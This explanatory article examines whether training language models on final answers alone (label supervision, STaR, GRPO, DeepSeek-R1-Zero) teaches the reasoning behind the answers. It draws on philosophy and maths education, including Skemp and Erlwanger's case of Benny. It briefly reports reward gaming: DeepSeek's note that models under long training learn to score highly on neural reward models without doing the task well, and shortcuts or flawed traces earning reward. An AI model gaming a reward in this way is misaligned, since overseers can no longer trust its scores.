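# Whether outcome-based training instils understanding of the reasoning behind answers

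## How models are trained on answers alone

Outcome-based training teaches a language model from final answers alone. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one after another. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, then adjust it for particular kinds of work. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and much of science, the adjustment often depends only on whether the final answer was right, and nobody grades the reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way learns to work answers out for the reasons that make them right or learns some other procedure that reaches the same answers.

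Developers train models on answers alone in two main ways. In label supervision, they give the model a question and train it to reproduce the correct answer. With an answer reward, the model writes a whole response, including its reasoning, and a program rewards the response if the final answer is right.

### Learning from labels

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, includes a problem in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The question is how many cookies each person eats. Under label supervision, the training example consists of the question and the label "6", without the working (4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6).

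Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and for labels that number is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct one:

L = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the question and y is the correct label. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. The loss falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and to zero at a probability of 1. If a label is several tokens long, its loss is the sum of the losses for each token. The training procedure calculates how each of the network's weights affects the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and then repeats this with the next batch of questions.

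The only information about the solution in that formula is y. A network might reach a probability of 0.9 through something like the multiplication and division above, or by adding the first two numbers in the question, since 4 + 2 is also 6. The loss is 0.11 in both cases. Adding the first two numbers would be a shortcut, a procedure that gives right answers on the training problems by using features unrelated to why they are right. Training would soon remove this shortcut, because it fails on most other word problems and would increase the loss on them. The protection against shortcuts therefore comes from the variety of the questions, and training would not remove a shortcut that worked on all of them.

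An early result suggests that models may learn little about solving math word problems from answers alone. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K dataset, reports that a six-billion-parameter model trained on full written solutions got 20.6% of the test problems right. The same model trained to output the final answer directly got 5.2%. However, the answer-only model both had less to learn from and couldn't write down intermediate results during the test, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

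### Imitating solutions that came out right

The text a model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. A developer can train a model to write traces with the same loss as before by making the whole worked solution the target, but then somebody has to write thousands of solutions. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by having the model write its own solutions.

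Zelikman and colleagues start with about ten questions that come with worked reasoning, and a large set of questions that come with answers only. Prompted with the worked examples, the model writes a reasoning trace and an answer for every question in the large set. A filter keeps only the responses whose answer matches the known one. The developer then fine-tunes the original model on the remaining traces and answers, and repeats the process using the improved model to generate responses, until accuracy stops rising. Questions that the model always gets wrong would never enter the training set this way, so for those the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and have the model write a trace leading to it. They then delete the hint from the training example, so the model appears to have reached the answer unaided.

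After training on its own reasoning traces, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, compared with 60.0% after training on the labels alone. On GSM8K it scored 10.7% and 5.8%. Apart from a handful of worked examples, both kinds of training used the same outside information, the correct answers, so the gain came from letting the model write traces and then imitate them.

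The filter, however, keeps any trace that ends in the right answer. One CommonsenseQA question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model wrote that the answer must be a place where a small dog would bark, added that squirrels are not small dogs, and concluded that the answer was a tree. Its reasoning contains no false statements but doesn't support the answer. A blind guess among five options is right a fifth of the time, and each lucky guess adds its trace to the training set. Sampling with more randomness made right answers with wrong reasoning more common, and in an addition task the model's written working became nonsense. Zelikman and colleagues left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) reports the same problem on logic puzzles, where guessing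 is easy and training on every trace with a right answer brought no meaningful improvement.

### Rewarding right answers

STaR discards failed attempts, but the method that has since become common uses them too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the ones that scored higher.

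A training step begins with one question, which the model answers several times over, with enough randomness that the responses differ. A program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The procedure then computes the advantage of each response, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

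Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The update raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in a response with a negative one. Larger advantages, positive or negative, produce larger changes. Most versions limit how much the model can change in a single step. PPO, an older method, trained a second network of similar size to predict the expected reward at each token. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

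Suppose a model answers the cookie question eight times. Two responses count the cookies properly, one adds the 4 and the 2, and five go wrong.

| Responses | Reasoning trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 2 × 12 = 96, then 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 | various | wrong | 0 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.484. Each right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The update reinforces adding the two numbers as strongly as it reinforces either of the proper solutions. Likewise, if one of the five wrong answers is correct until a slip in the final division, its correct steps get the same −0.77 as the slip.

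Because each response is scored relative to the others in its group, a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If the response that added 4 and 2 had been the only correct one of the eight, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops such groups from training, while *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) grades failures by type so that rewards can still differ in a group with no correct answers. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve properly, the only response reinforced can therefore be one that reached the right answer by luck.

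Researchers have varied the formula without changing this. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) subtracts the mean but leaves out the division, which in the cookie example would give +0.625 to all three right answers and −0.375 to the rest. GRPO can also use rewards that don't come from an answer check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) applies it to scores that a judge model assigns against a rubric, with eight responses per prompt. Whether a run is outcome-based depends on the source of its reward. When the reward comes from an automatic check, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

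### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Answer rewards became the standard way to train reasoning after DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), particularly its account of an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a base model, which had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and trained it using GRPO with 16 responses to each question and no worked solutions to imitate. The model earned one part of the reward for a correct final answer and the other, weighted equally, only for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags.

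The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among many attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's behaviour also changed in ways that the reward did not directly encourage. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its own steps, try other approaches and stop to reconsider, with a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait".

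The recipe appeals to other developers because it needs hard questions, reference answers and computing power, but no human-written reasoning. DeepSeek also avoided neural reward models, which are networks trained to score responses, because in its experience a model under long training learns to get high scores from them without doing the task well. This is harder to do when the score comes from a program that compares two numbers.

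A reward based only on answers can be fooled, as the cookie example shows. DeepSeek's reasoning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, where a blind guess earns the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The data excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. Guessing cannot explain the model's 77.9% score on a competition with numerical answers, but that score counts right answers without assessing the reasoning in the traces. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including reasoning, and credits this with the model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions for training to select from. The jump in accuracy therefore does not by itself show whether the reward taught the model new reasoning or drew out reasoning it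 had already learned.

### Grading the steps as well

A response with the right final answer and an invalid trace is a false positive. Cobbe and colleagues used the term in 2021 for solutions that reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning. The steps of a valid trace must be correct and sufficient to establish the answer. The squirrel trace is invalid because its steps are not sufficient, and the 4 + 2 trace because it contains an incorrect step.

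The obvious remedy is process supervision, which judges the reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction for language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They counted imitation of human-written solutions as process-based, since the steps are part of the target. They also paid people to read the model's solutions and mark the first major mistake in each. If the reward required a valid trace, the mean for the group of eight would fall to 0.25, the two proper solutions would get +1.73, and the response that added 4 and 2 would get −0.58, the same as the failures. *DeepSeekMath* describes a finer-grained version, in which every step receives a score and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on.

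DeepSeek has since moved in this direction for proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call the final answer an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, and report that models rewarded for final answers still often write invalid proofs. They trained a second model to grade whole proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0 and used its grades as the reward. Judging steps takes more work than comparing numbers, and only direct comparisons of the two kinds of training can show whether it produces better reasoning.

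False positives also get into the way researchers measure progress. A common yardstick is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses has the right final answer. With k = 1 it measures how reliably a model answers; with a large k, it measures whether the model can reach the answer at all. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it for a problem. Draw n responses, count the c that are right, and compute

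pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the cookie question, with three right answers out of eight, pass@4 comes to 1 − 5/70, or 0.93. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose counting a response only if its trace is correct too. That leaves two successes and a score of 0.79. One false positive makes the whole difference.

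In both label supervision and answer-based reward, the training signal depends only on the model's answer, not on the reasons an answer is correct. The model could still learn those reasons indirectly. Sound reasoning reaches correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so over many questions it should receive more reward. Wen and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions.

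## What would count as understanding the reasoning

Even if sound reasoning earns more reward on average, it is still unclear what a model would have to learn to count as understanding the reasoning behind its answers. Philosophers and mathematics teachers asked the same question about people long before language models. They found several meanings of "understanding", most of which suggest a test.

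### Having a reason and using it

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates imagines two guides to the town of Larisa. One knows the way. The other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take, and Socrates argues that this guide will lead travellers just as well. Meno wonders why anyone values knowledge more than correct opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless their owner tied them up. People tend to lose true opinions until they secure them with "causal reasoning" (W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation), and only then do the opinions become knowledge. Nobody could tell the two guides apart on an ordinary journey, but they might act differently if a flood closed the road or a confident stranger pointed the other way.

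A person can have a good reason for a belief but hold the belief for a different reason. In *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, Silva and Oliveira describe this as the difference between having justification to believe something and justifiedly believing it. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it.

*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes Keith Lehrer's much-disputed example of a superstitious lawyer. The evidence suggests that the lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone assumes he committed an eighth. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because his cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client's innocence of that murder, and recognises that it does. But the murders are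 so gruesome, and the wish to have found the culprit so strong, that the reasoning alone would not have convinced him, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief.

Lehrer held that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, because a person who decides solely by the cards doesn't know the answer. A language model would be in the lawyer's position if it wrote a valid trace but arrived at its answer some other way. On Lehrer's view the valid trace might be enough, while Goldman's view would also require that the trace led to the answer.

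Philosophers most often analyse basing as a kind of causation. In Kevin McCain's version, roughly, a belief is based on a reason if intervening on the reason would change the belief, and if the person's reasons would be enough to sustain the belief without its other direct causes. Researchers run a similar experiment on a model when they cut or alter its trace and check whether the answer changes.

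Two old difficulties with causal accounts affect these experiments. The first is that removing a cause may have no effect if another is enough. A table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle stays up when someone removes the middle leg, although that leg could have held it up alone. Similarly, deleting a model's trace might change nothing because the model can reach the answer either from the trace or without it. The second difficulty is that something can help cause a belief without being evidence for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. A trace could likewise change a model's answer merely because the model copies the last number it wrote.

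Some philosophers reject the causal account altogether. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists alternatives, including one that considers what people would say in defence of a belief if asked for their reasons. By that standard, the test would be to ask the model for the reasons behind its answer.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Suppose someone accepts a friend's claim that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. According to Alison Hills, whose account appears in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Understanding* (2021), this person may still not understand why giving is right, because they may have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. Hills thinks that understanding why something is true requires being able to explain that connection, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases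 with different reasons and conclusions.

For the cookie problem, this would mean explaining why the last step divides by 16, working out from 96 cookies and 16 people that each person gets 6, and solving a similar problem about crates of bottles. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, also argues that having a correct explanation is not enough. In his account, a person grasps a property that appears in an explanation to the extent that they can recognise instances of it.

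Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa deny that understanding requires abilities beyond those ordinary knowledge requires. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, a driver must be able to tell when it isn't. The dispute makes little difference to how one would test a model, since both sides agree that understanding involves abilities.

Philosophers disagree more about whether understanding requires being able to explain. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to being able to articulate reasons. An expert who sorts chicks by sex may know which are male without being able to say how they can tell, but it would be strange to say someone understood the US Civil War if they couldn't explain anything about it. Stephen Grimm thinks that understanding, like knowledge, can be inarticulate. Either way, a person's own sense of understanding is a poor guide. The psychologist Frank Keil found that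 people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken.

Hills's account also makes how someone acquired their understanding less important. She allows that a person could come to understand why a house burned down by happening to consult the only accurate source among many misleading ones. Others, including Grimm and Khalifa, hold understanding to the same standards as knowledge. If Hills is right, a model could gain understanding through rewards for answers alone, provided it ends up with the abilities.

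### Rules without reasons

Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, noticed that mathematics teachers used "understanding" for two different things. He used "relational understanding" to mean "knowing both what to do and why", and "instrumental understanding" to mean having a rule and being able to use it. He had previously called the second "rules without reasons" and had not counted it as understanding.

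Skemp tried to help a boy who had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the points, multiplying the whole numbers, and putting a point back so that the answer had as many decimal digits as the two numbers combined. The method works because tenths multiplied by tenths make hundredths. The boy didn't know this and used the same method for division, so he calculated 4.8 ÷ 0.6 as 0.08. The correct answer is 8, because the tenths cancel. He had also learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the other two and subtracting from 180°. He got ten questions right, then applied the method to exterior angles and got the next five wrong.

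Skemp compared the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. A visitor who has memorised a few routes will be lost after one wrong turn, while one who has explored and built a mental map can plan new routes and recover from mistakes. But somebody watching Skemp walk through the town couldn't have told whether he was following a route or improving his map. For the same reason, Skemp thought it very hard to tell from pupils' written work which kind of understanding they had, and recommended talking to them.

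He also acknowledged that instrumental understanding has advantages. It is usually easier to acquire, produces right answers sooner, and can be more reliable. Mathematicians who know the reasons for a rule often just use the rule, so a model that applies a rule without deriving it may be doing what a competent person would do. Whether the model also knows the reasons matters on problems where the rule no longer works.

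### The case of Benny

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old who was succeeding in mathematics with rules that were often wrong. Benny had used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI) since second grade. In this programme, pupils worked alone through a sequence of exercises and had to score at least 80% on a test to complete each skill. Benny had completed more units than most of his classmates, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Erlwanger was visiting the class to help struggling children, and talked to Benny because he was willing.

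| Exercise | Benny's method | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/10 as a decimal | 2 + 10 = 12, then place the point | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 + 0.4 | 3 + 4 = 7; two points, so two decimal places | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 × 0.5 | 7 × 5 = 35; two points, so two decimal places | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 + 0.8 | 2 + 8 = 10; one point, so one decimal place | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 3/10 + 4/10 | add the tops, keep the bottom | 7/10 | 7/10 |
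| 2/1 + 1/2 | add the tops, add the bottoms: 3/3 | 1 | 2½ |

Benny applied his methods consistently, could explain them, and didn't change them under pressure. He told Erlwanger that 4/11 and 11/4 both came to 1.5 and saw nothing wrong with that. He said fractions had "100 different kinds of rules", which he thought a very clever man had spent about 50 years working out.

Some of these methods gave right answers on whole types of exercise. Counting decimal places works for every multiplication of decimals, and keeping the bottom number works whenever two fractions share it. Where Benny's methods failed, the format of the course often helped him. Many exercises began with a worked example, and he traced over it, found the pattern and filled in the rest quickly. He needed only 80% to pass, so one answer in five could be wrong. If he scored lower, he studied the correct answers and changed his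 own to fit.

The answer key also made it harder for Benny to learn from his mistakes. It listed one answer for each problem, so if it gave 1/2 and he wrote 2/4, he lost the mark. He knew the two were equal, and concluded that a cross didn't necessarily mean his answer was wrong. He then applied the same reasoning to answers that were not equal. He had worked out 2 + .8 as 1.0 and 2 + 8/10 as 2 8/10, and insisted that these were the same answer, whatever the key listed. He described mathematics as "a wild goose chase" after the answers his teacher wanted. An aide marked his answers by comparing them with the key as fast as possible and returned the work directly to him, so his teacher would learn of a problem only if he raised it.

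Erlwanger concluded that the testing programme "rewards correct answers only regardless of how they were obtained". Benny's rules proved hard to correct. Erlwanger taught him in two 45-minute sessions a week for eight weeks, emphasising understanding, and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny could now write 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08. But he still said that .3 + .4 was .07, while 3/10 + 4/10 was .7, because only the first sum had decimals in it. Adding measurements troubled him more. He knew that his height and his friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30, and he began looking for an explanation.

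Benny was one pupil, and Erlwanger had no comparison group that learned the same material another way. The case also overstates the danger for language models, because training on varied questions would soon remove a rule that fails as often as Benny's. Skemp's boy with the triangles is a closer parallel, because his rule was right on all the practice questions and failed only on the next kind of question. But Erlwanger's interviews are still relevant to evaluating models, because by asking Benny to explain his answers he soon discovered what four years of tests had not shown.

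### Five properties that researchers can test

These accounts suggest five properties that a model could have when it gets a problem right:

- The trace is valid. Someone who knows the subject can check this by reading it.
- The answer depends on the trace. Researchers test this by cutting, altering or removing the trace, much as McCain's account of basing would suggest.
- The internal computation follows a general procedure, one that works for every problem of that kind, and not a shortcut. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity or infer the procedure from its pattern of errors.
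- The skill transfers to problems that differ in form, length or subject but need the same reasoning, as Hills requires.
- The model can explain why its answer is right and can detect errors in a flawed solution. A study of the ConceptARC puzzles, for example, scores the rule that a model states separately from its answer.

A model can have any of these properties without any of the others. The table gives an example for each pair.

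| Present | Missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | Dependence on the trace | A model has memorised that the cookie answer is 6. It writes correct working, but still answers 6 when someone deletes the working. |
| Valid trace | General procedure | A model recites a textbook proof word for word. |
| Valid trace | Transfer | A model solves three-step word problems correctly, but stops after three steps when a problem needs five. |
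| Valid trace | Explanation and error detection | A model does long division correctly, but approves a solution that drops the remainder. |
| Dependence on the trace | General procedure | A model writes "4 + 2 = 6" and answers 6. If someone changes the trace to "5 + 2 = 7", it answers 7. |
| Dependence on the trace | Transfer | A model relies on written column addition, but loses track of the columns in numbers longer than any it has practised. |
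| Dependence on the trace | Explanation and error detection | A model divides fractions by writing the second one upside down and multiplying, but can't say why this works. |
| General procedure | Transfer | A model can add any two numbers in digits, but doesn't recognise an addition problem in words. |
| General procedure | Explanation and error detection | A pocket calculator adds correctly and explains nothing. |
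| Transfer | Explanation and error detection | An expert sorts unfamiliar breeds of chick by sex, but can't say how. |

For many of these pairs, the reverse is also possible. A model could use a general procedure to add correctly inside the network but write an invalid trace of how it did so. It could also do well on new problems by having a separate shortcut for each type. Explanation can also exist without skill, as researchers have found models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

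Failure to transfer to a new problem is stronger evidence against understanding than an answer that does not depend on the trace, provided that the new problem needs the same reasoning and no additional knowledge. If an answer does not depend on the trace, the model may have memorised it, but it may also have worked the problem out soundly before writing anything, as people do when they solve an easy sum in their heads and write down the steps afterwards for a teacher.

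### Whether passing the tests would be enough

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that no performance, however good, could show that a computer program understands anything. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, based only on their shapes. His answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

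A common objection was that Searle is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, agreed that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese but argued that the process he carried out might, if it met certain other conditions. In McCarthy's view, one body could host both Searle's mind and the process, like Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde.

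Another reply is that understanding is nothing more than a set of abilities. People credit one another with understanding because of what they say and do, without inspecting inner states. Searle answered that the issue is what we mean when we say other people understand, not how we know it. Critics think this answer is too quick. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that if two speakers behave identically in every situation and only one "really" understands, the difference could never have affected anything, including human evolution. Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt argued that nobody can settle the matter without a definition of "understand" that provides a test. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already declined to define thinking and replaced the question of whether machines can think with a different one.

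The reply that understanding consists of abilities is most convincing when the abilities are demanding. Searle's thought experiment assumes a rule book good enough to answer every question as a native speaker would, including requests to explain an answer or find a mistake. Real tests sample a few abilities, and Benny passed his for years. Someone who equates understanding with abilities can still say Benny didn't understand decimals, because he couldn't add them.

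Searle's argument also applies to every program, whatever developers train it on. By his standard, neither a model trained on answers nor one trained on worked solutions understands anything, so his argument is no reason to think that the first understands less. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle about the room but thought that networks modelled on the brain might understand, and this possibility would apply equally to both models. The two models could still differ in all five of the properties above.

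## What theory predicts about answer rewards

Wen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, sound reasoning earns more reward on average in GRPO, which scores each response relative to the others in its group. Their theorem concerns only whether the reasoning traces are valid. A model could meet the theorem's conditions even if its answers didn't depend on its traces, or if it failed on new kinds of problem.

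### The expected advantage of a valid trace

Consider a single question. Let p be the share of the model's responses that have a valid trace. Let a be the chance of a right answer when the trace is valid, and b the chance when it is invalid. (A valid trace can still precede a wrong answer, for example if the model miscopies its result.) In a large group, the average reward is

m = pa + (1 − p)b

Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is s = √(m(1 − m)). GRPO subtracts m from each reward and divides by s. Responses with valid traces earn a on average, which makes their expected advantage (a − m)/s. Substituting the formula for m gives

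expected advantage of a valid trace = (1 − p)(a − b)/s

and the same steps for invalid traces give

expected advantage of an invalid trace = −p(a − b)/s

If a is greater than b, the expected advantage is positive for valid traces and negative for invalid ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily raises p.

Suppose that 20 of 100 responses have valid traces (p = 0.2). Of those, 18 have right answers (a = 0.9), as do 8 of the 80 with invalid traces (b = 0.1). The mean reward is then m = 0.26, with standard deviation s = 0.44. The expected advantage is +1.46 for valid traces and −0.36 for invalid ones, consistent with the theorem. But GRPO gives every right answer the same advantage, (1 − 0.26)/0.44 = +1.69, and 8 of the 26 right answers, or 31%, have invalid traces. The average for invalid traces is negative only because the other 72 have wrong answers and get −0.59 each.

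| Situation | p | a | b | Valid traces | Invalid traces | Flawed share of rewarded responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +1.46 | −0.36 | 31% |
| Later, if a and b stay the same | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.21 | −1.87 | 1% |
| A very hard question | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | +3.59 | −0.04 | 85% |
| An answer the model remembers | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.17 | +0.04 | 81% |

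The second row shows how the process should end. As valid traces become common, false positives almost disappear and training pushes harder against the remaining invalid traces. In the last row, the model has memorised the answer, perhaps because the question was in its pre-training text, and usually gives it regardless of the reasoning before it. If the model actually follows a valid trace, it can make a mistake at the end, so careful working is slightly less reliable than recall. The signs therefore reverse, and training favours the invalid traces.

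### Where the assumptions can fail

Wen and colleagues' proof assumes only that valid traces accompany right answers more often than invalid traces do. They acknowledge that this may not hold, and that training could then reinforce flawed reasoning. The proof would apply equally well to any other feature of traces that accompanies right answers more often than its absence does. Wen and colleagues themselves replace "valid" and "invalid" with "long" and "short" to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew during training. If longer traces are right more often, training makes traces longer.

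A shortcut can get answer rewards too, and the average for invalid traces can hide it. Suppose the eight flawed successes in the example all used the same shortcut, which always gives the right answer to this question, and the other 72 invalid traces always fail. Then b is still 0.1, but each trace that uses the shortcut gets +1.69, more than the +1.46 average for valid traces, because two of the 20 valid ones gave wrong answers. Once training has removed the 72 failures, the only invalid traces left use the shortcut, so b has risen to 1 and valid traces have a negative expected advantage. Wen and colleagues expect b to fall during training as spurious routes to the answer disappear, but their theorem doesn't prove that it will. Whether it falls depends mostly on how varied the training questions are, as in label supervision.

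The proof also assumes very large groups, but the signs don't depend on this. Within any group, a right answer never gets a lower advantage than a wrong one, and the advantages add up to zero, so valid traces still get a higher advantage on average if a is greater than b. Small groups do make individual updates less reliable. In the first example, about 11% of groups of eight would contain at least one right answer but none with a valid trace. The problem is much worse for the very hard question, where valid traces are so rare that 78% of groups of 16 with any right answer would reward only false positives, even though a valid trace is 18 times as likely as an invalid one to end in the right answer.

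A further assumption is that a positive expected advantage for valid traces makes them more common. This would be true if training could adjust each trace's probability separately, but one set of weights produces all the traces, so making one more likely also affects others that share some of its steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give an example in which this matters. A model chooses between two methods at each of two steps, and the questions are split evenly between types A and B.

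| Choices at the two steps | Type A questions | Type B questions |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1, then method 1 | right | right |
| Method 2, then method 2 | right | wrong |
| One of each | wrong | wrong |

Let q be the chance that the model chooses method 1 at any step. If it chooses method 1 at the first step, it will be right only if it chooses method 1 again, which has probability q. If it chooses method 2 at the first step, it will be right only if it chooses method 2 again and the question is type A, which has probability (1 − q)/2. Choosing method 1 first is therefore more likely to lead to a correct answer only when q is above one third. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model that starts above one third learns to use method 1 every time and answers every question correctly. A model that starts below one third settles on method 2 and answers half the questions correctly.

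This happens even though Wen and colleagues' main condition holds on every question. If only "method 1, then method 1" counts as valid and q is 0.3, then a is 1 for both types of question, while b is 0.54 for type A and 0 for type B. Valid traces have a positive expected advantage throughout, but they still disappear. The model uses method 1 twice on only 9% of attempts, while it uses method 2 twice and succeeds on 24.5%, and those successes make method 2 more likely at both steps.

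Barzilai and colleagues also show when training on right answers finds the correct steps. For each choice a model can make at a step, they define the task-advantage ratio as the chance of a right final answer if the model makes that choice, divided by the chance if it makes any other. Training makes a choice more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. When the correct choice at every step keeps a ratio above 1 by some fixed margin, the model learns the whole sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. However, each update could take a great many attempts on a hard problem, because their version of training discards failed attempts and tries again until one succeeds.

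In both analyses, the result depends on what the model could do before reinforcement learning began. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why DeepSeek's recipe worked poorly on a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model. They suggest that its starting values of p, a and b were worse, and that training converged to an inferior solution.

### Learning to follow a chain

The theorem about valid traces doesn't identify the procedure a model will adopt. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task simple enough to determine that procedure and test whether it transfers to longer problems.

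The prompt lists arrows between numbered points, in any order, and ends with a starting point. The arrows form two separate chains of equal length, and the model has to name the last point on the chain that contains the starting point. For example, if the arrows are 3→6, 5→2, 6→1 and 2→4 and the starting point is 3, the right answer is 1. The model writes one point after another and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 for the right end and 0 for the other, whatever it wrote in between.

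A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cannot solve this task for long chains if it has to answer immediately. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers before writing each token, which limits how much work it can do in sequence. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could answer immediately for chains of every length, very shallow logic circuits could solve a class of problems that computer scientists widely believe they cannot solve. The same is true if the model can write only a fixed number of steps before answering. Near-perfect accuracy on long chains would therefore be evidence that the answer depends on the written steps.

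But the written steps needn't form a sensible procedure. The obvious method is to follow the arrows from the starting point to the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a model can also get nearly full reward by usually stepping backwards, occasionally stepping forwards and almost never crossing to the other chain. It moves back and forth along the correct chain, for arbitrarily many steps, until it happens to reach the end. An answer reward doesn't distinguish this from the direct route.

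Training still leads to the direct route if enough of the examples are easy. In the theoretical model, the network starts with a slight bias towards stepping forwards and some chance of jumping to an unrelated point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward no longer depends on the steps before the jump.

Suppose the chance of a jump is 10% at every step. A model that starts two steps from the end can get there without jumping up to 81% of the time, so stepping forwards noticeably increases its reward. From 40 steps away, it can do so at most 1.5% of the time, so nearly all of its rewards are coin flips and stepping forwards makes almost no difference to them. But the model uses the same weights at every point on the chain, so it can learn from the easy examples to step forwards and then do the same on the hard ones.

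Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that what the model learns depends on how far from the end of the chain its training examples start. If a fixed share of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end, the chance of a wrong step falls below any chosen level in a training time that grows with the square of the chain's length. The model can then follow the chain from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any in training. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

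The proofs cover a transformer with one simplified layer, in which training changes only the attention weights (which determine what parts of the input the model uses). They also assume an initial preference for stepping forwards, so the theorem describes how training amplifies a weak existing ability.

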